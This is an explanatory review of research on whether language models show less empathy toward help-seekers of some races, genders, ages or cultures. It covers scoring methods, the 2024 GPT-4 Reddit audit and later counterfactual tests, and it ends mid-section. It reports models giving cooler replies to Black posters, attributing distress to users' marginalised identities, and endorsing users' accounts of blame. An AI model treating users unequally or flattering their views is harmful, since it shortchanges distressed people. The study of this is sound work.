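# Demographic disparities in the empathy language models extend to people seeking help

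## What empathy and equal treatment mean when a machine replies

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now answer people who write to them about grief, panic or loneliness. Researchers have tested whether the warmth and quality of those answers depend on the writer's apparent race, gender, age or country. For example, two people might send a chatbot the same message, "I failed my nursing exam again and I can't face telling my mum." One adds that she is a 32-year-old Black woman, the other that he is a 32-year-old white man. One of them gets "I'm so sorry, that's a lot to carry on your own. Is it her disappointment you're dreading?" The other gets "Failing an exam is common. You may wish to contact your tutor about a resit." The cooler reply contains nothing false or rude, and the person who receives it never sees the warmer one. The difference becomes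 visible only when someone scores many replies and compares the groups, so the findings depend heavily on how the scoring and comparison are done.

Estimates of how many people this affects depend on how the survey question is worded. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A week later the health-policy organisation KFF asked about "mental health or emotional well-being" and got 16%. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a review that includes the KFF figure, found estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users, with a weighted average of about 27%. Surveys that verified who was answering averaged 19% and the rest 36%, which is a reason to favour the lower figures. Use is higher among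 young people. In a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34% had used a chatbot for mental-health support at least once and 27% had done so within the past month, according to HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026). WUWM's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that, among 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17, nearly two-thirds used chatbots for company or in moments of stress as well as for schoolwork.

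Help-seekers (people who write to a model or a forum for emotional or mental-health support) differ demographically from the general public. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Stade, Tait and colleagues, 2026) found that US adults who use language models for this support are more likely than others to be young, male and Black. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote less empathic replies to Black posters when Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) audited it in *Can AI Relate*.

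### Expressed empathy and the EPITOME scale

This research measures expressed empathy, which is the warmth, understanding and interest visible in the text of a reply. It doesn't address whether a language model feels anything for the person it answers. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) developed a way to score expressed empathy, designed for human volunteers on support forums. They acknowledged that the empathy a help-seeker perceives may differ from the empathy a reply expresses. But asking people in distress to rate replies is difficult and ethically risky, and therapy research had found that expressed empathy is associated with good outcomes.

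Recipients seem to care about more than the text. In experiments described in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), people rated AI-written responses as more empathic than human ones and said they felt more heard, but still preferred a human when they could choose who would respond. A score for expressed empathy measures how empathic a response seems but doesn't measure this preference.

The scheme that Sharma and colleagues devised is called EPITOME. It has three parts, each with a score of 0, 1 or 2. Emotional reaction is warmth or concern, interpretation is a show of understanding, and exploration is asking about what the person left unsaid. A reply earns 1 on a part for a vague or generic attempt and 2 for a specific one. For the message about the nursing exam, some invented sentences would score like this:

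| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Exams can be resat." | "It'll be all right." | "I feel really sad for you." |
| Interpretation | "Email your tutor." | "I understand how you feel." | "You must be dreading that conversation." |
| Exploration | "A revision timetable helps." | "What happened?" | "Are you scared she'll be ashamed of you?" |

A whole reply might read, "I feel really sad for you. I understand how you feel. Your college probably offers a resit, so email your tutor tomorrow." It scores 2 for emotional reaction, 1 for interpretation and 0 for exploration, an average of 1.0. The sentence about the resit may be the most useful of the three, but it adds nothing to the score because EPITOME doesn't count advice or information as empathy.

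Ordinary replies score well below that. Sharma and colleagues had people label 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network. Of the 3,081 Reddit replies, 2,600 had no exploration and only 148 had a strong emotional reaction. Their counts give an average of about 0.52 across the three parts. This low average matters later, when a gap of a few hundredths of a point is expressed as a percentage.

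### Scoring thousands of replies

Eight crowdworkers, trained by phone, labelled those pairs. This method is too slow for a study that compares many models and many groups. Researchers have three ways to avoid this problem.

One way to score empathy is with a trained classifier, a small language model fitted to human labels so that it predicts the score of a new reply. On TalkLife, the classifier that Sharma and colleagues built matched the human label for about 80% of emotional reactions and 87% of explorations. The second figure somewhat overstates the classifier's skill, since always answering "none" would have been right for about 73% of explorations. Such a classifier may also fail on text unlike its training data. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, trained models on 18 empathy-related tasks and applied each model to the other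 17. Success depended heavily on how precisely the original task had defined empathy, and they concluded that evidence for using existing classifiers in new settings is lacking. A classifier trained on volunteers' short forum replies is in a new setting when it scores a chatbot's long, polished paragraphs.

Another way to measure empathy is to have a second language model judge replies using the scoring rules. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared such judges with three human experts and with crowdworkers on 200 real conversations. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an early 2025 model, and lower between the experts and crowdworkers.

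Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *The Biased Oracle*. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write speeches in which a doctor breaks a diagnosis to patients of various ages and origins, and then had both models score all the speeches from 1 to 3. The correlation between the two models' scores was below 0.5. GPT-4o's scores were about 0.3 points higher, and it inflated the scores of its own speeches. Whether they found a difference by age depended on the judge. GPT-4o rated the speeches to children and older patients as warmer than those to middle-aged patients, but that gap was not significant in Claude's scores.

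The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kumar and colleagues' judges read messages by human supporters, which vary a lot in quality. In the other study, many of the speeches scored near the top of a three-point scale, and nearly all did on understanding patients' feelings, which left little variation for two judges to agree about. But audits of chatbots resemble the second study more than the first, so a demographic gap that only one judge model detects is weak evidence.

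Human raters are the remaining option and the usual check on the other two. Even experts disagree on parts of EPITOME. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, their agreement was 0.76 on exploration, where raters can look for a question in the text, but only 0.29 on interpretation, so a difference between groups on interpretation deserves less trust. Raters who can see the writer's race or sex may also bring their own attitudes to the scoring. Gabriel and colleagues masked such details before two clinical psychologists read the replies. With any of these methods, errors that affect all groups equally make differences harder to detect, but errors that vary by group could create a gap by themselves.

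### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

EPITOME has no place for one thing a supportive reply often does, which is to take the writer's side. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, built a scheme that includes it. They score nine behaviours, which fall into three groups:

- Soothe: comfort, as when a reply says that the person's hurt makes sense, affirms their worth or calms them down.
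- Reframe: a different way to see the situation, for instance that the other person may have snapped because of stress.
- Endorse: agreement with the writer's own account of causes and blame, as in "They clearly don't respect you."

Chi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reply to 2,991 Reddit posts, half from people venting and half from people asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two judge models from other companies scored 8,930 of the replies. Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, while endorsing behaviours appeared in 19% to 40%. Both roles made the model more soothing. The friend role also made it endorse more and reframe slightly less (by 0.21 and 0.08 standard deviations), while the therapist role made it endorse less and reframe more. Endorsement is a concern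 when a reply treats a guess about someone else's motives as fact, but it can be appropriate, since some people who complain of unfair treatment have been treated unfairly.

They then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults with no clinical training. Where two clinically trained raters had both marked an endorsing behaviour, most lay raters noticed it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). The lay raters noticed 86% of the soothing. They also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. The 60% is a rough figure because there were only 30 cases and the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. The judge models agreed with the trained raters better than the history of GPT-4o might suggest, each reaching a kappa of at least 0.63 with the raters' average on all three groups of behaviour.

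Chi and colleagues compared roles and kinds of post, not demographic groups, but their result matters for demographic comparisons too. A model could give two groups equally soothing replies while challenging one group's interpretations and going along with the other's. Neither an EPITOME score nor a survey of how helpful people found the replies would be likely to reveal this difference.

### Two tests of equal treatment

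The usual standard in this literature is demographic parity, the condition that scores have the same distribution in every group:

P(Y | A = 0) = P(Y | A = 1)

Y is the score of a reply, A is the group the writer belongs to, and the vertical bar means "given". Under the formula, a randomly chosen reply has the same chance of any particular score whichever group it went to. Researchers usually compare averages instead, as Gabriel and colleagues did, which is a weaker check. If every reply to one group scores 1, while half the replies to another score 0 and half score 2, the averages match even though the groups are treated differently.

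An audit applies this check to the replies given to real messages from members of each group. A counterfactual test instead compares replies to versions of one message that differ only in the cue to the writer's identity. The cue may be explicit, such as the statement "I am a 32-year-old Black woman", or implicit, such as a name, a dialect or a mention of natural hair, from which a reader could guess the writer's identity.

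The two tests can disagree, because groups may write about different things or in different ways. Chi and colleagues found that venting drew more soothing replies than asking for advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's replies average 0.60 on EPITOME when people vent and 0.40 when they ask for advice, whoever they are. Group A vents in half its messages, so the replies it gets average 0.50. Group B vents in a quarter of its messages, so the replies it gets average 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.45. An audit would find a gap of 0.05 between the groups, although changing the identity cue in any message would not change the score of the reply.

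The averages can also match when the chatbot treats the groups differently. Suppose every reply to group B scores 0.05 lower than a reply to the same message from group A would, and three-quarters of group B's messages are venting. Group B's average is then 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.50, the same as group A's. The audit would show parity even though a counterfactual test would show a penalty in every reply to group B.

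So an audit does not show whether the model reacted to identity, whether or not it finds a gap. A counterfactual test does, but only for the cue the experimenter inserted, and some cues are hard to change without changing something else. For example, rewriting a message in another dialect also changes the words the person used to describe their trouble. People also disagree about whether fair treatment requires identical replies, and neither test resolves that.

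Percentages also need care. Group B's score of 0.45 is 10% lower than group A's 0.50, but the gap of 0.05 is 2.5% of the scale, which runs from 0 to 2. A gap of this size would appear if 15 in every 100 replies dropped by one level on one of the three parts. For a chatbot that averaged 1.50, the same gap would be only about 3%, so a warmer model can look fairer in percentage terms even when the gap hasn't changed.

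*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six direct comparisons between models' replies and doctors' replies, all involving GPT-4 or other models of that era. In five of them, raters found the models' replies more empathic. A high average does not rule out a gap between groups, because a model can write more warmly than doctors do to every patient and still write less warmly to some patients than to others.

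## Replies to real posts from people seeking help

Later work on race and chatbot support often cites the audit that Gabriel and colleagues published in November 2024. They collected 12,513 posts from 26 Reddit forums and 70,429 replies from other users. Some forums, such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, are open to anyone in distress, while others, such as r/malementalhealth and r/BlackMentalHealth, serve a particular group. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 reply to some of the posts and compared how much empathy those replies expressed toward different groups of posters.

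The model version gpt-4-0613 had written all of these replies by 15 February 2024. OpenAI has released many models since, so the scores may not describe the chatbots people use at the end of 2026.

GPT-4 replied under five different sets of instructions. Three specified only a style, that of a social-media post, a mental-health forum or a clinician. The other two used the forum style and, to try to reduce any gap, added an instruction either to ignore the writer's race, gender and age or to take them into account.

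### Guessing who wrote each post

People on Reddit seldom state their race, so Gabriel and colleagues had to infer it. One method was a program that estimates race from dialect. It classed 11,965 of the posts as White-aligned English and 80 as Black-aligned. In r/BlackMentalHealth it classed 480 posts as White and 7 as Black, and in r/blackladies and r/blackmen it classed none as Black. Not everyone who posts in those forums is Black, but the program identified too few Black writers there to be useful for this purpose.

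The researchers used GPT-4 itself for the audit. They prompted it to predict the ethnicity, age and gender of a post's writer and explain why, or to answer "no prediction". The prompt included two worked examples. In one, the writer calls herself a teenage Asian woman. In the other, GPT-4 had inferred that the writer was Black from her mention of knotless braids, and female partly from her mention of "my bf".

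One of the researchers then labelled a random sample of 100 posts by hand, writing "unknown" when unsure. The researcher and GPT-4 agreed on race for 94% of the posts, on age for 84% and on gender for 81%. In most of the disagreements, the researcher had written "unknown" and GPT-4 had guessed.

The 94% figure counts it as agreement when both labellers answer "unknown". If 85 of the 100 posts gave no clue to race, the two could agree on all of those and still disagree on 6 of the other 15. So the figure doesn't show how often GPT-4 was right when it named a race.

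Gabriel and colleagues defend the method by arguing that the labels capture the impression a reader forms, and that forum users make similar guesses. That is reasonable if the question is whether GPT-4 responds differently to people it takes to be Black. But a Black writer whose post contains no hint of race is put in the "unknown" group, so the audit can't show how GPT-4 treated Black writers in general.

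### Two psychologists compare GPT-4 with Reddit users

Gabriel and colleagues assessed the quality of the replies before comparing demographic groups. Two licensed clinical psychologists read 50 posts, each with one reply, without being told which replies came from a person. GPT-4 had written 56% of the replies, in forum style and at most a few lines long. The psychologists scored each reply on the three parts of EPITOME. They also scored, from 1 to 5, how well it encouraged the poster's own reasons for making a change, a measure from motivational interviewing, a counselling method. Each cell below gives the first psychologist's average, then the second's.

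| Measure | Reddit users | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction (0–2) | 0.23, 0.50 | 0.86, 1.11 |
| Interpretation (0–2) | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.75, 0.93 |
| Exploration (0–2) | 0.27, 0.05 | 0.43, 0.43 |
| Encouraging change (1–5) | 2.08, 2.31 | 3.08, 3.13 |

GPT-4 was much warmer and asked somewhat more, but it showed no more understanding than the Reddit users did. Gabriel and colleagues suggest this is because a model, unlike a person, can't say "I've had panic attacks too." They also report that GPT-4 was 48% better at encouraging change. That figure matches the first psychologist's scores, but the second's give about 35%. One psychologist found GPT-4's replies too direct. The two psychologists' agreement on empathy was only fair to moderate, with a kappa between 0.25 and 0.42.

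The psychologists' scores also raise a doubt about the rest of the study, which used trained classifiers to score replies. The psychologists gave GPT-4 an average of 0.43 for exploration, while the classifiers gave its forum-style replies between 0.00 and 0.12. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable because the psychologists read shorter replies to different posts, but it would be odd for a model to ask more questions when it has less room. More likely, classifiers trained on Reddit users' comments miss some of the ways GPT-4 asks about a person's feelings. Gabriel and colleagues had tested the classifiers on held-out comments and got F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) of 80.5% to 92.7%. But they tested only whether the classifiers could tell some empathy from none, not whether they could tell a score of 1 from a score of 2, and GPT-4's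 average for emotional reaction depends largely on that second distinction.

### Scores by race, gender and age

The audit used a subset of 878 posts. GPT-4 had labelled 253 of the writers Black, 58 Asian and 47 White, and had made no guess about the race of the other 520.

The Reddit users' replies already differed in empathy by the poster's race. Averaged over the three parts of EPITOME, replies scored 0.447 for posters labelled Black and 0.439 for those labelled Asian, compared with 0.503 for both White posters and posters of unknown race. The Black–White gap of 0.056 is 11% of the White posters' score and about 3% of the scale. Black posters got far more replies, though, an average of 17.3 per post, compared with 7.2 for posters of unknown race, 5.6 for White posters and 4.5 for Asian posters.

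GPT-4's replies had gaps in the same direction, and their size depended on the instructions. The table lists the cases where Gabriel and colleagues report significantly lower scores for Black posters. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Emotional reaction, Black vs White | Overall score, Black vs unknown |
|---|---|---|
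| Social-media style | none reported | p = 0.01 |
| Forum style | p = 0.01 | none reported |
| Clinician style | p < 0.01 | p = 0.03 |
| Forum style, ignore identity | p < 0.02 | p < 0.01 |
| Forum style, consider identity | none | none |

GPT-4's replies did not vary significantly in interpretation under any of the instructions. Two other models, GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Mental-LLaMA, also wrote less empathic replies to Black posters than to posters of unknown race in nearly every setting. GPT-3.5's replies were warmer overall than GPT-4's, although GPT-3.5 was older and weaker.

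The paper's abstract and introduction give different figures for the gap. In the abstract, empathy in replies to Black posters is 2% to 13% lower than in replies to posters of unknown race. In the introduction, it is 2% to 15% lower for Black posters and 5% to 17% lower for Asian posters, "compared to White or Unknown Race" posters. The wider range for Black posters may simply come from adding the comparison with White posters. MIT News' *Study reveals AI chatbots can detect race* used the introduction's figures, which readers are likely to have seen in the press. The abstract also describes empathy for Black posters as lower than for any other group, which is hard to reconcile with the larger range for Asian posters.

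GPT-4's overall scores were mostly around 0.5, so a 13% gap is about 0.065 points. That would happen if one reply in five dropped by a level on one of the three parts. A 2% gap is about 0.01 points, which would take the same drop in about three replies in a hundred. An individual would not notice the smaller gap, and perhaps not the larger one, but a service that answers millions of people would give slightly less empathetic replies to many of them.

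Gabriel and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or age. They don't report the group sizes, but these may well have been only 22 for women, 23 for men and 9 for writers aged 25 or over. Every emotional-reaction average for each group matches a whole number divided by that size, after rounding. In one setting, older writers had an overall score of 0.67 and younger writers 0.52, a gap that was larger than the racial ones but not significant. These results are too weak to show that GPT-4 treated men and women, or older and younger writers, alike.

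The racial comparisons have a milder form of the same weakness, because only 47 posts represent White writers. If emotional-reaction scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 2, a gap between the 47 White and 253 Black posts would have to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant. Tests with so few posts usually miss true gaps smaller than that and tend to overestimate the ones they detect.

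There were also many tests. GPT-4 and race alone allow 80 comparisons, from five sets of instructions, four scores (the three parts and their average) and four pairs of groups. About four would pass the 5% threshold by chance if the groups didn't differ, and the paper describes no correction for this. Replies to Black posters repeatedly scored lower, so chance in each separate test is a poor explanation. But these results aren't independent, because they use the same posts. If those 47 White posts happened to be ones that draw a warm reply from anybody, they would have drawn it under every set of instructions.

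### Eleven posts with the identity changed

The same paper includes a small counterfactual test, and its results look quite different. Gabriel and colleagues started from 11 Reddit posts that gave GPT-4 nothing from which to guess the author's identity. They wrote eight versions of each, making the writer Black or White and male or female, with either an explicit or an implicit cue. Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk replied to the posts as if to a friend, with at most ten replies per post. GPT-4 replied in forum style, and the classifiers scored everything. These are the overall scores:

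| Writer | GPT-4, implicit cue | GPT-4, explicit cue | People, implicit cue | People, explicit cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Black man | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| White woman | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| White man | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

With no cue at all, GPT-4 scored 0.53 and people scored 0.42.

Gabriel and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores varied little and concluded that identity cues affected it less than they affected people. One gap stands out, with replies to the explicitly Black woman scoring 0.47, 15% below the 0.55 for the explicitly White woman. But replies to Black men scored higher than replies to White men with both kinds of cue. GPT-4's four scores for Black writers average 0.50, and its four for White writers average 0.51. On emotional reaction, where the audit had found its clearest Black–White gaps, the averages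 are 1.34 and 1.36. The crowdworkers' averages on that part differed more, at about 0.70 for Black writers and 0.88 for White writers.

In the paper, people replied more warmly when the demographic cue was implicit than when it was explicit, for every group except Black women. MIT News instead described Black women as the exception to GPT-4's consistency.

The researchers calculated that they needed at least 64 samples to detect an effect of moderate size. They had only 11 posts and seem to have reached that number by collecting several replies to each. Some of GPT-4's exploration scores average 0.02, which is impossible with only 11 replies. Extra replies to one post reduce the randomness in how the model words things, but the sample is still 11 for judging how a cue would work in posts about other troubles. If the effect of a cue varied between posts with a standard deviation of 0.15, the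 average effect over 11 posts would be uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction. The difference of 0.08 between Black and White women is within that range, as is the largest gap found in the audit, about 0.075 points.

So this test can't settle whether GPT-4 reacted to race, but it makes a very large reaction unlikely, at least for these cues and this one set of instructions.

### What the groups wrote about

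In the audit by Gabriel and colleagues, the effect of a writer's identity is especially hard to separate from the effect of the post's subject, because GPT-4 assigned the racial labels from the content. It put a post in the Black group if the post mentioned race, hair, family or something else that suggested a Black writer, and in the unknown group if it found no such clue. Comparing those groups therefore means comparing posts that bring up race or culture with posts that don't.

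The forums add to the problem. Three of the 26, r/BlackMentalHealth, r/blackladies and r/blackmen, are for Black users, and they supplied 689 posts in total. The paper doesn't list which forums the 253 posts in the Black group came from, but these three probably supplied many of them. Someone in r/blackmen might ask how to find a Black therapist in a small town. A good answer would be mostly information, which earns no credit under EPITOME. Someone in r/depression might write that they can't get out of bed, and nearly any decent answer would begin with sympathy. Even a model that ignored race would score lower on the first post than on the second. There were also three times as many replies to Black posters as to White ones, which is another sign that the groups were posting in different kinds of conversation.

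The gap in the Reddit users' own replies also fits this explanation. The same posts drew less empathy from people and from GPT-4. This could be because they share a bias, which the model may have learned from people, or because the posts call for a more practical answer. For GPT-4, the counterfactual test slightly favours the difference in posts, since the gap nearly vanished once the posts were the same, but 11 posts are too few to put much weight on. For people, bias looks like the stronger explanation, since the crowdworkers showed less empathy to Black writers even when the rest of the post was identical.

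Gabriel and colleagues don't describe matching posts on forum, topic and severity before comparing groups, which could have narrowed the possible explanations for any difference. But matching can also hide a disparity that arises from how people write about distress. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, found that they could predict depression from the Facebook posts of White people in their sample but not from those of Black people. If a chatbot has the same limitation, it will miss distress in some Black users' messages and answer them less warmly. Adjusting for the wording of the messages would remove this disadvantage from the results even though the users still experienced it.

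De Freitas (2024) offered another explanation for that finding in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* Social media is public, many people consider it taboo to disclose mental illness there, and Black users who also face prejudice may save such disclosures for private settings. This matters for every audit built from forum posts. Reddit users are usually anonymous, which makes disclosure easier than on Facebook, but they are still writing for an audience. The same people may be franker with a chatbot, and the differences between groups may be larger or smaller there.

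### Mothers, fathers and three other forums

Star's (2026) poster for the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, *Evaluating Supportive LLM Behavior Over Multiple Turns across Demographics*, examined gender and parenthood more closely than Gabriel and colleagues did. It used 172 Reddit posts from people with at least moderate distress who were asking for support. The posts came from r/Mommit, r/Daddit, r/AskMen, r/TwoXChromosomes (a women's forum) and r/NonBinary. The poster doesn't name the model that wrote the replies.

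Most audits give a model the whole post at once. People usually tell a chatbot their troubles bit by bit, so Star split each post into separate details and fed them to the model one at a time, with a second model choosing which detail should come next. A classifier then estimated the probability that each reply was empathic. The averages were:

- women's forum: 0.537
- fathers: 0.516
- mothers: 0.514
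- men's forum: 0.503
- non-binary forum: 0.498

The differences among the five forums are statistically significant (p = 0.0065) but small, with a gap of 0.039 between the highest and lowest. When the model got the whole post in one message, its reply scored 0.040 higher than the average reply in the step-by-step conversation, so how the model received a story affected the score about as much as which forum the story came from.

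Star gave more attention to a second measure, on which the disparity looks much larger. Star checked how often the reply had the same tone as the user, using VADER, a program that classes text as positive, neutral or negative from its wording. The tones matched for 80.6% of mothers and 45.7% of fathers. Star calls this the "Dad Deficit", and in *From Pittsburgh to Barcelona* (2026) presents it as the main finding and a possible sign that AI support serves some groups less well.

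The empathy scores don't support that conclusion, since fathers and mothers scored almost the same, with fathers very slightly ahead. Tone matching is also a doubtful measure of support. If a father wrote, "He screams every night and I'm at the end of my rope," a reply that began "You're clearly a caring dad, and there are good ways to make this easier" would probably count as positive and therefore as a mismatch, even though it might be just what he needed. A model could answer everyone in the same hopeful tone and still produce a large gap if mothers' posts contained more positive words than fathers' posts. The figures are also rough, because there were about 35 conversations per forum. The reported test (p = 0.039) checks whether the five forums differ at all, not whether mothers differ from fathers. Star repeated the analysis with conversations matched for length and got the same ordering,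 which rules out length as the explanation but not topic or tone.

A larger study by the same researcher and two colleagues suggests that the differences between forums may reflect the topics people post about. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, ran 472 posts from the same five forums through two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 7B. They recorded which of 12 kinds of support each reply contained, rather than giving it a single empathy score. Nine of the 12 varied in frequency between forums for Llama, and eight did for OLMo. With Llama, 66% of replies to posts from r/Daddit contained advice, compared with 50% for the women's forum. Encouragement was most common for r/AskMen, at 45%, and least common for the women's forum, at 29%. Both models validated the writer's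 perspective most often in r/NonBinary and least often in r/Daddit.

Star and colleagues attribute these differences to the content of the posts. Fathers on r/Daddit tend to bring concrete problems that invite advice, such as daycare, custody hearings or a child's late milestones. Posts on r/AskMen are more often reflections on a relationship, a career or growing up without a father, where there is no single problem to solve and encouragement is a more natural reply. Star and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence that a model treats demographic groups differently. The forum differences remained after they adjusted for the model's apparent estimate of the writer's distress, but their design couldn't identify which features of the posts were responsible.

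Replies to r/NonBinary had the lowest empathy score on Star's poster, but in this study, with Llama, they were the most likely of the five to contain empathy, at 38% of replies compared with 27% for r/AskMen. The measures differ, and the models may too, so neither result refutes the other. Anyone claiming that a particular group gets the least empathy therefore has to specify the measure. Human coders in the larger study also agreed only weakly on what counted as empathy.

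Both studies drew on a collection described in *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026). It contains about 200 posts from each of six forums (the five above and r/Veterans), and 321 people rated the distress in them. The paper treats the forums as "approximate community contexts" and not as demographic groups; a grandmother, for example, can post in r/Daddit. The sampling favoured posts with obvious signs of distress, which probably makes the forums look more alike than they are.

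Among r/Daddit posts drawn at random, without a search for distress, fathers' odds of seeing distress in a post were about seven times those of other raters. Only the fathers knew which forum the posts came from, so shared experience doesn't fully explain the difference. The estimate is also very imprecise (95% interval 2.4 to 22), and in the full collection the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, the result suggests that some fathers express distress in a way outsiders overlook, which is a reason to take their posts seriously.

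Language models can also misread distress unevenly across groups. Aquilina and colleagues had three families of open models judge the same posts. The models overestimated distress in 40% to 42% of posts from the women's, non-binary and veterans' forums, but in 27% of those from r/AskMen, where they also underestimated it most often. GPT-5, a 2025 model, overestimated and underestimated distress about equally often overall, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more often overestimated it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 more often underestimated it.

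Errors like these could affect warmth even if the model doesn't respond to gender itself. Star and colleagues found that Llama's replies contained more empathy and less teaching when it appeared to perceive more distress. A model that overestimates distress in women's posts and underestimates it in men's would therefore be warmer to women. This fits the order of the women's and men's forums on Star's poster, but not r/NonBinary, where the empathy score was lowest even though the open models also overestimated distress. Testing the idea would require measuring perceived distress and expressed empathy together in a large current model, which nobody has done yet.

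### Have the gaps shrunk in newer models?

No one appears to have repeated the audit by Gabriel and colleagues on a current model with the same scoring. The closest study is *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026), a much larger counterfactual test. It used 1,307 real posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or loneliness, excluding any that already mentioned the writer's identity. It added one sentence, such as "I'm Black" or "I'm an immigrant", to the start of each post and left the rest unchanged. Six models replied, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the older GPT-4o-mini.

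The models handled basic safety almost equally across groups. Within each model, the rates at which replies recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources differed by less than 2% between marginalised identities (such as Black, gay or disabled) and majority ones (such as White or straight). No model refused to engage more often with marginalised writers. Goel and colleagues suggest that disparities like the racial gap in the 2024 audit may have decreased as models and their safety training developed.

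That is possible, but their results can't confirm it. They did not score warmth, and a reply can recognise the risk, give the right phone number and still be cold. They also did not test GPT-4 itself, so there is no earlier score from the same test to compare with the new ones. The equal treatment they found might already have existed in 2023.

The models' explanations of a person's distress did differ clearly by identity. In replies to the self-harm posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to the writer's identity 8.7% of the time when that identity was marginalised and 0.3% of the time when it was a majority one, although nothing in the posts made the connection. The rate for immigrants was 34%. The reply to one post about worries over rent mentioned "financial worries" when the post was prefaced with "I'm White", but mentioned "your immigration status" instead when it was prefaced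 with "I'm an immigrant".

A classifier for expressed empathy might well score the second reply highly, because EPITOME gives higher scores to specific interpretations whether or not they are right. Goel and colleagues point out that part of any measured improvement in empathy towards marginalised users could therefore come from assumptions about them. Anyone repeating the 2024 audit on today's models would have to check for this before counting a smaller or reversed gap as progress.

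## Experiments that change only the writer's identity

With a counterfactual test, researchers don't have to guess who wrote a message or adjust for the different troubles that different groups write about.

The simplest way to change the writer's identity is to state it, and experimenters often do so in terms that no help-seeker would use. A woman in Seoul who is upset after a quarrel might mention that her mother wants her married by thirty, but she wouldn't announce that she is female and belongs to Confucian culture. Such a blunt label could give identity more influence over the reply than it has in an ordinary conversation. It could also have less influence than a subtle cue, because developers train models to be careful about race and sex, and a stated race may trigger that caution when a name or a dialect doesn't.

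Holding the content fixed can also create implausible people. If a story about a divorce is labeled as coming from someone "under 18", the reply is poor evidence of how a model treats teenagers. Goel and colleagues used one-sentence openings, such as "I'm an immigrant", which are closer to how people write, but they did not score warmth.

### 315 versions of the same user

Gabriel and colleagues had only 11 posts for their counterfactual test. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) used 300 accounts of emotional experiences, averaging 20 words each. The accounts come from ISEAR, a collection of about 8,000 questionnaire answers in which some 3,000 people described times when they felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. The experiences are real, but the writers weren't asking for help, and some of the experiences are happy.

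Malik and colleagues gave each account to the models with 315 different personas. A persona has up to three labels, and any of them can be blank:

- Culture: Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe, English-speaking, Confucian, West and South Asia, Latin America or African-Islamic. These groups come from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by their values.
- Gender: male, female, non-binary or gender-queer.
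- Age: 0–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54 or 55+.

Counting the blanks, there are 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 personas, and pairing each with every account gives 94,500 combinations. The researchers ran them in April and May 2025 on Meta's Llama-3-70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now well behind the best models.

In the first message, the user stated the persona in a fixed form, such as "I am a 0-17 age category, Protestant Europe culture and male gender", and asked, "Who am I?" In the second, the user gave the account and asked for a response "based on my description and identity". The system prompt also stated that an appropriate response considers the speaker.

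The experiment instructed the models to take identity into account, so giving everyone the same reply would have gone against the instructions. The results therefore show how these models tailor a reply when asked to, and may overstate how much they do it unprompted.

A classifier scored each reply on the three parts of EPITOME. The paper calls these scores "cognitive empathy", which is confusing because one part, emotional reaction, measures warmth. It uses "affective empathy" for a separate task in which the model had to name the emotion in the account.

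To measure the effect of one label, Malik and colleagues used the average treatment effect:

τ(a) = E[Y(s, a) − Y(s, ∅)]

Here, s is the account, a is the label, ∅ is a persona with no labels, Y is the reply's score, and E is the average over the 300 accounts. If the replies averaged 0.80 with no label and 0.90 with the label "female", the effect of "female" would be +0.10.

### Fewer questions for Confucian personas

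The Confucian label, which covers East Asian societies such as China, Japan and South Korea on the map, had the largest effects. The table shows how much it changed two of the scores, alone and combined with age and gender labels.

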